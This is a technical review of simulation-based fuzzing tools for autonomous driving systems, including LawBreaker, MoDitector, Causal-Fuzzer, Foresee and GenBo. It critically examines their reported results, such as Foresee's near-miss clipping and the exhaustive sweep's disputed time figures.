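LawBreaker encourages variety by keeping the closest test case for each target it hasn't reached. Once a run reaches a target, LawBreaker drops that target, so the search gains nothing by repeating the same violation. In AV-Fuzzer, by contrast, the test cases closest to a crash produce most of the next generation, however similar their crashes are.

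Across Apollo 5.0 and 6.0, LawBreaker found violations of 14 of the 24 laws, and 173 of its test cases ended in accidents. In one case, Apollo hesitated at the stop line on yellow and then crossed on red. However, the search reached only slightly more targets than random testing. Averaged over three traffic situations and both versions, 420 test cases reached 23 of the 82 targets with the search and 20 with random testing. No search reached more than 27. Some targets are probably unreachable in a given situation, such as running a red light on a road without traffic lights, so the most a search could reach may be well below 82.

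The 14 broken laws also include cases of overcautious driving. Article 38 allows a vehicle that has crossed the stop line to continue on yellow, but the formula requires it to start moving within two steps. A vehicle that waits therefore violates the formula, even though the law permits it to go but does not require it to. Sun and colleagues call this kind of violation inefficient driving.

### Different driving, same module

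The fuzzer BehAVExplor, by Cheng and colleagues, favours test cases that make the ego vehicle drive in new ways. It compares the vehicle's motion with its motion in earlier runs, using measurements such as speed and acceleration. If the ego vehicle has only braked in its lane so far, the fuzzer favours a test case that makes it swerve.

Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that motion alone is a weak measure of variety, because two lane changes can look the same even if the next lane is empty in one and occupied in the other.

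An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that varied driving doesn't guarantee varied causes of collisions either. They ran BehAVExplor and AV-Fuzzer on Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules, for six hours in each of four traffic situations. They then checked which modules had made errors before each collision.

| Module that alone made errors | AV-Fuzzer | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
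| Perception | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction | 17 | 57 |
| Planning | 23 | 9 |
| Control | 2 | 3 |
| No single module | 47 | 190 |

BehAVExplor found almost three times as many collisions, 265 compared with 98. But Wang and colleagues could trace only 75 of them to a single module, which was the prediction module in 57 cases.

### MoDitector and the responsible module

Wang and colleagues therefore built MoDitector, which searches for failures of a module that the tester names. A crash counts only if that module made errors in the last half second and the others did not. MoDitector checks each module separately:

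- For perception, it compares the detected objects with their true positions and sizes.
- For prediction, it compares each predicted path with the one the object actually took, after allowing for errors from perception.
- For planning, it checks whether the planned path runs into the predicted path of another object.
- For control, it compares the vehicle's actual motion with the plan.

If a run ends without a qualifying crash, MoDitector scores it as follows:

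score = errors of the named module − average errors of the other modules − smallest distance to another road user

Suppose the tester targets the prediction module, and the ego vehicle comes within 2 metres of another car in two runs. In the first run, prediction errors total 1.5 and the other modules' errors average 0.2, giving a score of −0.7. In the second, prediction errors total 2 and the others average 1.6, giving a score of −1.6. MoDitector favours the first run, despite its smaller prediction error, because the cause is clearer. It makes small changes to the speeds and weather in high-scoring test cases, and usually gives the vehicles in low-scoring ones new routes.

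Wang and colleagues compared it with AV-Fuzzer, BehAVExplor and random testing, using three-hour searches in four traffic situations:

| Named module | MoDitector | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 |

Each figure is the total for all four situations, averaged over three repetitions. Over all modules, MoDitector found 216.7 failures, and BehAVExplor, the best of the other methods, found 79.0. BehAVExplor's results for the individual situations add up to about 85, not 79.0, but the gap is large either way.

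The totals may not reflect equal computing time. In one situation, MoDitector found 83.7 failures, but only about 61 of its runs fit into three hours, so it must have had a separate search for each of the four modules. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the other methods also had four searches per situation. If those methods had only one, MoDitector used four times as much simulation and found fewer failures per hour than BehAVExplor. MoDitector's lead for each named module is more reliable, because each of those figures came from one three-hour search. Without the part of the score that compares modules, prediction failures fell from 75.3 to 33.

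To check the diagnoses, Wang and colleagues replayed each crash, replacing the blamed module's output with correct output. This prevented 89% of the crashes attributed to perception or prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control. For planning and control, however, the "correct" output was an immediate emergency stop, which would prevent many crashes whatever their cause.

Knowing which module failed narrows the developer's search but doesn't identify the fault. The 75.3 prediction failures could come from dozens of errors or from one bad assumption about how cars change lanes.

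### Causal-Fuzzer and the circumstances of a crash

Tang and colleagues combine the traffic, the ego vehicle's action and the outcome in one measure. Their Causal-Fuzzer divides the space within 50 metres of the ego vehicle into eight sectors and four rings, which gives 32 areas. Each area has a value of 1 if it contains an NPC vehicle and 0 if it doesn't. Five more values record whether the ego vehicle is accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or driving steadily. The last two record whether the ego vehicle caused a collision and whether an NPC did.

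After a run, a statistical method uses the changes in these values to estimate which ones influenced others. The result is a graph with an arrow for each influence. In one run, a collision caused by an NPC had arrows leading to it from an NPC at the front right, another at the rear right, and the ego vehicle's acceleration. Collisions count as different if different combinations of arrows lead to them.

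Causal-Fuzzer also uses the strength of these influences to choose which NPC vehicle to change. In one example, a car in the next lane has an influence of 0.73 and a car in the opposite lane has an influence of 0.04. Causal-Fuzzer mutates the car in the next lane with a probability of 0.73 / 0.77, or 95%, and the other car with a probability of 5%. It uses this method for about half of all mutations and makes the rest at random.

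| Average per ten-hour search of Apollo 7.0 | Violations | Different combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 5.5 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| random testing | 7.5 | 5.6 |

The 98.4 is the number of violations, although the paper's abstract presents it as a measure of diversity. The search found 12.9 different kinds of violation by Tang and colleagues' definition, about 90% more than AV-Fuzzer. The 134% increase they report is relative to DoppelTest, which found fewer kinds than AV-Fuzzer.

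DoppelTest found nearly six times as many violations as random testing (42.4 versus 7.5), but the violations from random testing were slightly more varied. A search can therefore find many more failures without finding more kinds of failure.

Calling the method "causal" also overstates what it can show. It assumes that each value is a weighted sum of its causes plus continuous random noise, which fits poorly with values that can only be 0 or 1. The arrows describe the circumstances of the crash but not what went wrong inside the software. Causal-Fuzzer would therefore probably count crashes 1 and 2 as different if the surrounding vehicles were in different areas, even though both come from the same perception fault.

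### Varying a test while keeping its cause

After developers fix a fault, they need to search for similar failures instead of different ones. Re-running the original failing test shows only that the software now handles that one case. A better check uses several variations of the test that would trigger the same fault if it were still there.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) generates such variations from failures found by DriveFuzz. A large language model reads the test case, the oracle's verdict and the available logs, and proposes an explanation. For a collision, the explanation might be that a parked car partly blocks the route and the ego vehicle doesn't slow down in time. The model then suggests changes that should preserve this interaction, such as different weather or a new position for the parked car. A conventional program turns the suggestions into exact coordinates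 and checks them, because a language model might place a car off the road. The new tests are run on Autoware in CARLA, and people then review the evidence to decide whether the original cause is still present.

The oracle's verdict isn't enough for that decision. In one example, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle on the ego vehicle's route. A language model that received only the label "collision" produced a test in which the ego vehicle ran a red light. Even if the test had produced another collision, it could have had a different cause. Some variations keep the dangerous interaction but weaken its visible result, and Cao and colleagues count these separately as boundary cases.

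Cao and colleagues compared Bug2Scenario with a simpler method that leaves the whole task to the language model, testing both with six models. The share of tests that clearly kept the original cause was 6.7 percentage points higher with Bug2Scenario. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the methods were equally good (p = 0.104). With boundary cases included, the difference was 10.6 points (p = 0.011). These results only weakly support their conclusion that the method produces reliable regression tests. The "root cause" is also the language model's explanation of the interaction, and they say it is not meant to replace detailed debugging of Autoware's modules.

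### What practitioners want to know

*From Research to Practice* reviewed research together with 21 practitioners at a car maker. The review started from 12 questions practitioners had proposed, and five practitioners rated how important each question was. Two questions about end-to-end systems tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5: how the software's design affects the way it should be tested, and how to argue that testing is complete.

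The reviewers started with 1,389 papers and selected 16 for the question about design and only one for the question about completeness. All 16 cover methods for generating critical test cases, including AutoFuzz. The practitioners also considered CoCoMagic, which searches for tests where two versions of a driving system behave differently, and thought it could support regression testing as the software changes.

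AutoFuzz needs scenarios in which the tester can freely change fields such as other vehicles' starting positions and speeds. A recorded drive that the simulator replays exactly doesn't allow that.

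## Fuzzing around near misses in a recorded drive

Most simulated drives end safely, and the fuzzers described so far use little from them beyond a score. The log of a safe drive also shows when the ego vehicle came close to a crash. A near miss is a moment in a failure-free run when a small change would have caused a failure. Naziri and Stocco built a fuzzer, Foresee, that finds near misses in a finished simulation, cuts out a few seconds around each one and varies only those segments.

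DriveFuzz and AV-Fuzzer simulate the whole drive again each time they change a test case. If the near miss comes 40 seconds into the drive, every new version has to run for 40 seconds to reach it, and a change made at the start may mean that the two vehicles never meet. A clip that starts just before the near miss avoids both problems.

Foresee has three parts. A forecaster picks the moments, a clipper rebuilds the traffic as it was shortly before each one, and a mutator changes one NPC.

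### Picking the moments

The forecaster reads the log of the drive and selects the vehicles that came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and the pedestrians who came within 50 metres. It records when each was closest, then checks which of them crossed the ego vehicle's path.

An oncoming car in the next lane never crosses that path, but it could still be dangerous if the ego vehicle drifted. An ADS may drive slightly differently each time it runs the same test case, so the forecaster also calculates paths that the ego vehicle could have taken. In their preprint of August 2024, Naziri and Stocco show how it adds a small random error to the heading *ψ* and the speed *v* at every time step Δ*t*:

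*ψ*′ = *ψ* + turn rate × Δ*t* + heading error

*x*′ = *x* + (*v* + speed error) × Δ*t* × cos *ψ*′

*y*′ = *y* + (*v* + speed error) × Δ*t* × sin *ψ*′

If any of these paths comes within 2 metres of the NPC's recorded path, the NPC counts as critical. Suppose the oncoming car passes 3.5 metres to one side while the ego vehicle drives at 8 metres per second. If the errors leave the heading 3 degrees off for five seconds, the ego vehicle drifts 2.1 metres towards the car's path, which reduces the gap to 1.4 metres. The forecaster checks only the geometry and doesn't run the driving software, which might have corrected the drift.

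The forecaster then sorts the NPCs into six levels of risk:

1. pedestrians who cross the ego vehicle's path close to it
2. vehicles that do the same
3. pedestrians who cross the path farther away
4. vehicles that cross the path farther away
5. vehicles that don't cross but come within 2 metres of one of the calculated paths
6. other nearby vehicles that don't cross

Within a level, the NPC that came closest to the ego vehicle's path ranks highest. The moment when an NPC was closest to the ego vehicle is a risky point, and the tester decides how many to use per drive.

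Here is how the forecaster might rank the road users in an invented 48-second drive:

| Road user | Closest to the ego vehicle | What the forecaster finds | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| car at a junction | 5.8 m, at 31.4 s | crosses the path close by | 2 |
| pedestrian | 30 m, at 12 s | crosses the path farther away | 3 |
| oncoming car | 3.5 m, at 20 s | one calculated path comes within 2 m | 5 |
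| car two lanes away | 7 m, at 40 s | no calculated path comes within 2 m | 6 |
| car in a side street | 25 m, at 44 s | too far away | discarded |

A tester who fuzzes around two points per drive would use the near misses with the car at the junction and with the pedestrian. The oncoming car came much closer than the pedestrian did, but it ranks lower because it stayed out of the ego vehicle's path.

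### One near miss, from the log to the crash

In this drive, the ego vehicle goes straight across the junction at 8 metres per second and at 31.0 seconds reaches the point where its path crosses the other car's. The other car, travelling at 6 metres per second, gets there at 32.2 seconds, so they miss each other by 1.2 seconds. The numbers are made up, but the events follow an example that Naziri and Stocco illustrate with images from CARLA.

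The clipper extracts the five seconds on either side of the risky point, from 26.4 to 36.4 seconds. It puts every NPC back where it was at 26.4 seconds, with the same model and direction, and starts the ego vehicle from its recorded location. CARLA accepts only certain waypoints as the end of a route, so the clipper uses the valid waypoint nearest to the ego vehicle's position at 36.4 seconds. It also places the NPCs 2 metres above the road and lets them drop, because some maps contain invisible objects at road level, and contact with them would be recorded as a collision.

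The mutator changes the NPC that came closest. It either swaps the vehicle for another model of the same type, if the new one fits between its neighbours, or gives the NPC a new steering angle. Foresee makes four mutated versions of each clip and runs them all.

In one version, the mutator replaces the crossing car with a faster model that drives at 7.5 metres per second. The car starts 34.8 metres from the crossing point and now arrives after 4.6 seconds, at the same moment as the ego vehicle. If the ADS doesn't react, they collide. The ADS has time to react, because the ego vehicle starts about 37 metres away and needs only 8 metres to stop with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier. Foresee saves this clip as a failure.

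The example assumes the clip also restores the vehicles' speeds. Naziri and Stocco list the location, direction and model of each NPC, but not its speed. If the vehicles start from a standstill, the clip doesn't reproduce the timing of the original near miss and tests a different encounter in the same place.

They describe the steering mutation as slight, but the mutator draws its value at random from −1 to 1, CARLA's whole range from full left to full right. This can make a crash unavoidable. Suppose a car 1.5 metres to one side of the ego vehicle veers toward it by 20 degrees at 8 metres per second. It hits the ego vehicle after 0.55 seconds, barely longer than the half-second reaction time assumed earlier. Foresee relies on CARLA's collision detector and doesn't check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash.

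### Other ways to choose the moment

To test the forecaster separately, Naziri and Stocco kept the clipper and the mutator but replaced the rule that chooses the moments. The simplest alternative clips the drive around random waypoints on the route.

Another alternative uses SelfOracle, which estimates risk from camera images. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour prediction for autonomous driving systems*, designed it to estimate a driving network's confidence during a drive, so that a system could react before it misbehaved. It contains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers (two in the version that Naziri and Stocco used) and then tries to rebuild the image from them. The autoencoder is trained on images of normal driving, so it should rebuild a familiar street well and an unfamiliar one badly. The reconstruction error is the average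 squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, and a large error is a warning that the driving network may also be in unfamiliar conditions.

To choose moments from the drive, Naziri and Stocco averaged the error over the images between each pair of neighbouring waypoints. If three images between one pair have errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, that stretch of road scores 0.03. They then cut clips from the drive around the stretches with the highest scores.

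An unfamiliar view is different from a dangerous one. An unusual shopfront can raise the error on an empty road, and the front camera may not capture a car approaching from the side. Naziri and Stocco also trained this SelfOracle on only 151 images, less than eight seconds of driving at 20 images per second. They kept the set small because an autoencoder trained on too many images also rebuilds risky scenes well and no longer gives a warning. But with so little footage, many ordinary streets on the map may have looked unfamiliar, so a better-trained version might have been a stronger competitor.

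*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) calculates how uncertain the driving network is while it drives. A tester could also use this kind of score in Foresee, in the same way as SelfOracle's.

### Foresee against random points and SelfOracle

The comparison used 120 routes on CARLA's Town10 map, from five scenarios:

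- someone crosses in front of the ego vehicle (16 routes)
- an obstacle appears just after a turn (46)
- other vehicles run a red light (19)
- the ego vehicle makes an unprotected left turn (19)
- the ego vehicle turns right across traffic (20)

Naziri and Stocco removed the routes that already ended in an infraction, which left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for TransFuser. They tried one, two or four risky points per route and clips of 6 or 10 seconds, and repeated every search three times. Clips shorter than 6 seconds often produced invalid simulations.

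The table gives the average results for 10-second clips with up to four points per route. Foresee found the most collisions in this setting. For InterFuser, it found about 40% as many as clipping every second of the drives did.

| Collisions with | InterFuser: random | SelfOracle | Foresee | TransFuser: random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poles, pavements and other objects | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
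| pedestrians | 5.0 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 7.0 |
| vehicles, frontal | 0.3 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| vehicles, lateral | 22.3 | 30.7 | 69.7 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 20.3 |
| vehicles, rear | 4.0 | 32.3 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |

For InterFuser, Foresee found nearly three times as many collisions as random points and 44% more than SelfOracle. Its lead over SelfOracle may be more important than the totals suggest, because almost half of SelfOracle's collisions were rear collisions, nearly all from the scenario with an obstacle after a turn. If another vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind in these cases, the driving software was often not at fault. Without rear collisions, the totals are 82 for Foresee and 33 for SelfOracle.

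Similar caution applies to the lateral collisions, which make up 74% of Foresee's total for InterFuser. Some probably happened because an NPC steered into the ego vehicle's side. The comparison between the three methods is still fair because they all used the same mutations, but InterFuser may not have been at fault in all 93.7 collisions.

Naziri and Stocco also say that Foresee finds more diverse failures. The table supports this only when Foresee is compared with SelfOracle. Random points produced all five types of collision for InterFuser and the same four types as Foresee for TransFuser. The types are also coarse, because they distinguish collisions only by what the ego vehicle hit and on which side.

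The paper's headline figure of 128.7% more failures than random points combines the two driving systems. It mostly reflects InterFuser, for which the increase was 187%, compared with 37% for TransFuser. After correction for multiple comparisons, Foresee's lead for InterFuser was statistically significant against random points in three of the six settings and against SelfOracle in one. For TransFuser, it was not significant against either method in any setting. With only five scenarios and three repetitions, the tests could have missed a real advantage.

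Naziri and Stocco report that Foresee is 2.49 times as fast as random points and 1.42 times as fast as SelfOracle. These figures are ratios of the areas under curves of the number of collisions found so far. If one method always has twice as many collisions as another, its area is twice as large, even if both find their first collision at the same moment. For InterFuser, Foresee's area was 1.44 times SelfOracle's, exactly the ratio of their final collision totals. The speed figures therefore add little information to the collision counts.

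### Where the forecaster chose badly

Another test kept only the forecaster's distance check. Naziri and Stocco call this proximity ranking, although it takes the NPCs that came within range in order of appearance, not distance. With InterFuser, it found 30 collisions from 335 points, while Foresee found 93.7 from 274. Random points also produced more collisions per point than proximity ranking. Being near the ego vehicle is therefore a poor sign of danger by itself, and the forecaster's checks on crossing and drifting are useful.

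With TransFuser, however, proximity ranking found more collisions than Foresee, 34 compared with 28, though it used 384 points and Foresee used 179. When the tester limited proximity ranking to two points per route, it found 17 collisions from 203 points. Foresee therefore made better use of its runs, but a breakdown by scenario is less favourable:

| TransFuser, collisions by scenario | Random | Proximity | SelfOracle | Foresee |
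|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone crosses in front | 5.7 | 13 | 13.7 | 17.0 |
| obstacle after a turn | 10.0 | 3 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| others run a red light | 1.3 | 6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| unprotected left turn | 3.7 | 7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| right turn across traffic | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Foresee's lead over random points comes entirely from the first scenario. In the other four combined, fuzzing from random points found 15 collisions and Foresee found 11. In the two turning scenarios, proximity ranking found 12 collisions and Foresee found almost none. The extra points explain some of this gap, but the forecaster clearly missed moments that could lead to a crash.

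Naziri and Stocco report that TransFuser failed on fewer of the original routes than InterFuser and crashed in about 4% of Foresee's runs, compared with 8% for InterFuser. They suggest that the results depend on the driving system and that simpler settings are enough for TransFuser because it is more prone to failure, but by these figures InterFuser is the more prone of the two.

The order within the ranking also seems to matter little. For InterFuser, the top-ranked points of all the routes produced 24 collisions from 88 points, the second-ranked points produced 33 from 86, and the third- and fourth-ranked points together produced 37 from 100. The top points therefore produced the fewest collisions per point, when they should have produced the most if the ranking worked as intended, possibly because the forecaster puts pedestrians first, while nearly nine in ten of the collisions involved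 vehicles.

### Does the near miss cause the crash?

Running a clip also restarts the driving software in the middle of traffic, possibly from a standstill, and this alone could lead to a crash. A tester could measure the effect by running each clip once without a mutation, but none of the published result tables includes such a control.

Naziri and Stocco ran clips from Town10 in fog and heavy rain without changing any NPC, and 46 of 776 runs (5.9%) ended in a collision. In clear weather with mutated NPCs, the collision rate across both systems was 6.7%. Bad weather may be about as dangerous as a mutated NPC, but the restart may have caused some of the collisions in both experiments.

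In a separate analysis, Naziri and Stocco took the most critical encounter with an NPC in each safe drive and measured the shortest time to collision, the distance and the difference in speed. They trained a classifier on these values to predict which encounters had led to a failure during fuzzing. It identified 64 to 86% of the failures in four scenarios and 31% in the right-turn scenario, but only 12 to 41% of the encounters it flagged had led to a failure. Some failures came from encounters in which the NPC was over 150 metres away and the time to collision was almost 25 minutes.

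Naziri and Stocco think these results suggest that the failures are not trivial, because they arise from subtle combinations of conditions instead of one extreme value. But an encounter at 150 metres is hardly a near miss, so something else probably caused those crashes, such as the mutation itself or another road user. The data came from clipping every second of the drives, so it also includes moments that Foresee's forecaster would not have chosen.

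Foresee also found 291 collisions in 2,386 runs with the two systems on four more CARLA maps, and 181 of them were lateral. Naziri and Stocco didn't test random points on those maps, so the results don't show whether the forecaster chose better than chance there.

### What Foresee adds to DriveFuzz

Foresee needs a safe drive to start from, and an ordinary fuzzer produces many, so Naziri and Stocco combined Foresee with DriveFuzz. They ran one round of DriveFuzz on the failure-free routes, used Foresee on the drives that still hadn't failed, and then repeated both steps once.

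| New failures | DriveFuzz, round 1 | Foresee, round 1 | DriveFuzz, round 2 | Foresee, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 18 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| TransFuser | 21 | 11 | 16 | 6 |

For InterFuser, Foresee added 31 failures to DriveFuzz's 33, and for TransFuser it added 17 to DriveFuzz's 37. In the second round, DriveFuzz found no new failures in the scenario where other vehicles run a red light, while Foresee found one more for InterFuser and four more for TransFuser.

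These failures add to what DriveFuzz found, since each came from a drive in which DriveFuzz had caused no failure. It is less clear whether Foresee was the best use of the extra time, because DriveFuzz improves its test cases over many rounds and two rounds give it little chance to improve them. A fairer test would run DriveFuzz alone on one group of routes, for as long as the two fuzzers take together, and compare the total number of failures.

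### Apollo's widening swerves

Naziri and Stocco also ran Foresee on version 8 of Apollo, and 30 of 144 runs ended in a failure. Apollo got stuck in five of these and collided with something in the other 25. Only four of the collisions were with other vehicles, and the other 21 were with objects such as walls, poles and benches.

They trace these crashes to the way Apollo avoids other cars. When an NPC approaches its lane, the planning module draws a sharper path around it. The control module overcorrects trying to follow that path, and the car begins to weave. Suppose the car is half a metre left of its planned path and steers back so hard that it ends up 0.6 metres to the right. If every swing is 20% wider than the last, the sixth overcorrection takes it about 1.5 metres off the path, which may be enough to leave the lane. The perception module doesn't reliably detect the objects beside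 the road, so nothing stops the car from hitting them.

This is stronger evidence of a fault than a lateral collision, because Apollo avoided the NPC and then crashed by itself. A search that scores test cases only by the distance to other road users might miss such a crash, since the gap to the NPC grows as Apollo swerves away. However, all 21 crashes could come from one fault. Naziri and Stocco compare the weaving to the behavior of a badly tuned PID controller, which corrects a vehicle's course according to how far it has strayed. The right tuning depends on the vehicle, so the problem could lie in how Apollo was fitted to CARLA's car instead of in Apollo itself.

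### Searching for the point where the outcome flips

Foresee can find a failing clip that resembles a safe drive, but it doesn't measure the smallest change that would have caused the failure. GenBo, the tool Biagiola and Tonella (2023) present in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, searches for that change directly. It looks for boundary state pairs, which are almost identical starting states where one leads to a pass and the other to a failure.

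GenBo changes only the ego vehicle's state, which consists of its position, speed and orientation on a fixed track. In the experiments, the states in a pair could differ by at most 0.4 metres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees. The vehicle also had to start with its centre inside the lane, at no more than 30 km/h and no more than 20 degrees off the direction of the road. Without such limits, GenBo could create a failure just by starting the car pointed off the road.

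The search starts with a state from a safe drive and a slightly harder neighbour. If the driving software passes from both, GenBo makes a series of increasingly difficult pairs without running them, for example by raising the speed:

| Pair | Starting speeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 and 21 km/h | both pass |
| 1 | 22 and 23 km/h | both pass |
| 2 | 24 and 25 km/h | 24 passes, 25 fails |
| 3 | 26 and 27 km/h | both fail |

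It knows the result for pair 0 and runs pair 3 next. Since both states fail, the boundary must lie between pairs 0 and 3, so it runs pair 1 and then pair 2, where the outcome flips. The method saves hardly any runs in a series this short, but in a series of 100 pairs it needs to run only about seven or eight, because each result halves the remaining candidates.

Biagiola and Tonella tested Dave-2, a neural network that steers a car from camera images, in the Donkey Car simulator. A run passed if the car stayed in its lane for 12.5 seconds. In one pair, the car stayed in its lane when it started at about 24 km/h but left it at about 27 km/h. GenBo found an average of 10.7 pairs per search for the least-trained version of the network and 5.9 for the best one. A simpler evolutionary search with the same mutations found 5.2 and 0.8.

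Near the boundary, the same state can pass in one run and fail in the next. GenBo therefore repeats both runs of each new pair three times and keeps the pair if the outcomes differ at least twice. After the search, Biagiola and Tonella tested every pair ten more times, but kept any whose outcomes differed at least once. Some of the pairs they kept may therefore lie in a region where the outcome is mostly chance, rather than at a sharp boundary.

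Biagiola and Tonella also used the pairs for training. They let an autopilot with full knowledge of the track drive from the failing states and added its steering to the network's training data. On eight new tracks, the best network's average success rate rose from 19% to 33%, though it still never completed three of them.

Dave-2 only has to keep its lane, so these experiments contain no near misses with other road users. A tester could still apply the same idea to a clip from Foresee. In the invented drive, the other car caused a crash at 7.5 metres per second but not at 6. Three more runs, each halfway between the highest speed without a crash and the lowest speed with one, would narrow the gap to about 0.2 metres per second. This only works for a quantity that the tester can adjust in small steps, so it can't be applied to a swap of vehicle models.

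Halving the range can also miss a failure that lies between two values at which the system passes. Learning by Cheating, for example, hit a pedestrian only when the car ahead drove at the middle of three speeds.

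## The exhaustive sweep as an upper bound on discoverable failures

Foresee runs clips from at most four moments of a drive, so its collision count alone doesn't show how much it missed. To estimate that, Naziri and Stocco also ran clips from every second of the same safe drives. They treat this sweep as an upper bound on the failures a search can find. With ten-second clips, Foresee found 94 collisions, 40% of the sweep's 233. The sweep shows that Foresee missed many collisions, but it is not an upper bound, and the 40% is not the share of near misses that Foresee found.

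### A clip for every second

The sweep keeps Foresee's clipper and mutator but drops the forecaster. With six-second clips, it skips the first three seconds of a drive, because each clip starts three seconds before its centre. Every later second becomes the centre of a clip, so a 48-second drive yields 45 clips. Each clip gets four mutated versions, in which one NPC has a new vehicle model or a new steering angle. That makes 180 runs, or 45 minutes at the reported average of 15 seconds per run. Foresee uses at most 16 runs for the same drive, or up to four minutes.

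Neighbouring clips share five of their six seconds, so the sweep simulates most moments many times. Naziri and Stocco accept this overlap because the same mutation can have a different effect when it starts at a different time. If a car steers left three seconds before it would meet the ego vehicle, it may be gone by then, but if it steers left only one second before, it may hit the ego vehicle.

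The sweep is feasible because time is the only dimension it searches exhaustively. Doubling the length of a drive roughly doubles the number of runs, whereas adding a parameter to a grid with ten values per parameter multiplies that number by ten. Even so, Naziri and Stocco found the sweep so resource-intensive that they ran it only for InterFuser.

| Average collisions | Safe drives | Sweep, 6 s | Foresee, 6 s | Sweep, 10 s | Foresee, 10 s |
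|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone crosses in front | 15 | 51.0 | 13.3 | 34.7 | 13.3 |
| obstacle after a turn | 40 | 128.3 | 31.3 | 77.7 | 39.0 |
| others run a red light | 14 | 66.3 | 16.3 | 68.0 | 21.7 |
| unprotected left turn | 17 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 46.3 | 14.3 |
| right turn across traffic | 17 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Total | 103 | 271.0 | 73.0 | 233.3 | 93.7 |

Foresee found the most failures when it used up to four points per drive. In that setting, it reached 27% of the sweep's total with six-second clips and 40% with ten-second clips.

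### Collisions per hour

The sweep found more collisions, but Foresee found them faster:

| | Collisions | Stated hours | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep, 6 s | 271.0 | 64 | 4.2 |
| Foresee, 6 s | 73.0 | 4.7 | 15.5 |
| Sweep, 10 s | 233.3 | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| Foresee, 10 s | 93.7 | 6.4 | 14.6 |

Naziri and Stocco report the ten-second result as a 318% increase in efficiency, meaning Foresee was about 4.2 times as fast. A tester couldn't keep up that pace by running Foresee for longer, because the forecaster found only 2.7 points per drive on average, even though it was allowed four. After five hours, Foresee has no points left, and the tester can only try more mutations at the same ones. It therefore couldn't sustain its rate of 15.5 collisions per hour for the sweep's 64 hours, which would produce almost 1,000 collisions. The sweep found 198 more collisions than Foresee in 59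 more hours, or 3.3 per additional hour.

Foresee's stated hours also seem to leave out the time spent simulating the original drives. With six-second clips, it ran four versions at each of 275 points, which at 15 seconds per run takes 4.6 of the stated 4.7 hours. Both methods need a recording of every drive before they can cut clips from it. If each of the 103 drives took two minutes to simulate, both methods would take 3.4 hours longer. Foresee's rate would fall from 15.5 to 9.0 collisions per hour, while the sweep's would barely change, from 4.2 to 4.0. A tester who already has the recordings can ignore this extra time.

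### Forty-three days or sixteen

Naziri and Stocco also write that the sweep took around 43 days across three repetitions, which doesn't match the hours they use for the collision rates. One repetition with both clip lengths takes 64 + 66.5 = 130.5 hours, so three take 391.5 hours, or about 16 days. If those hours already cover all three repetitions, the total is about five and a half days.

All three figures appear in Naziri and Stocco's August 2024 draft and again in their version for the April 2026 ICSE conference, so the mismatch isn't a late typing error.

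They don't state how many runs the sweep needed, but a reader can estimate it from the average run times of 15 and 30 seconds. Each time figure then implies a different average length for the same 103 drives:

| Stated time | Clips per drive | Average length of a drive |
|---|---|---|
| 64 hours, 6 s clips | 37 | 40 s |
| 66.5 hours, 10 s clips | 19 | 24 s |
| 43 days, both lengths, three repetitions | 68 and 66 | 71 s |

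The drives can have only one average length, so at least two of the figures of 24, 40 and 71 seconds are wrong or measure something else. For example, the 43 days might include restarts and failed simulations. The run times may also be wrong, since at 30 seconds per run, Foresee's ten-second clips would have taken 9.1 hours, not 6.4.

A comparison with random sampling supports the 66.5-hour figure. Clips around random points produced 32.7 collisions in 1,116 runs. At that rate, 233 collisions would take about 8,000 runs, or 66 hours at 30 seconds each. The check is rough because random waypoints are spread along the road, while the sweep's clips are spread over time. A long wait at a red light therefore makes up a larger share of the sweep than of the random sample.

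Foresee found collisions faster than the sweep whichever figures are right. With six-second clips, it found about four to seven times as many per hour. With ten-second clips, it found about three to fourteen times as many, so the 318% figure is not reliable.

### What the sweep can bound

In their 2024 draft, Naziri and Stocco introduce the sweep as an approximate upper bound on the failures "that our approach can observe" with enough time and resources. In the results of both the draft and the final paper, they make the broader claim that the sweep showed "the maximum number of collisions discoverable".

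An exhaustive search does give a strict upper bound for any search that selects from the same runs. Let *S* be the set of runs in the sweep, *T* any selection from it, and *F* the number of failures in a set. Then

*F*(*T*) ≤ *F*(*S*) for every *T* ⊆ *S*

If 271 of the sweep's recorded runs ended in a collision, any selection from those runs can contain at most 271 collisions. Foresee ran its own simulations instead of selecting from the sweep's runs, so it could find a collision that the sweep never produced. It drew steering angles at random and centred its clips on the exact frame in which an NPC came closest, which could be up to half a second from the nearest whole second.

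The sweep found more collisions than Foresee in every scenario. But it used many times as many runs, so it would probably have found more even if its choice of moments and mutations left out many failures.

### Four random mutations per clip

The sweep covers the timeline thoroughly, but it tries only a few of the changes a tester could make at each moment, including at most four steering angles per clip.

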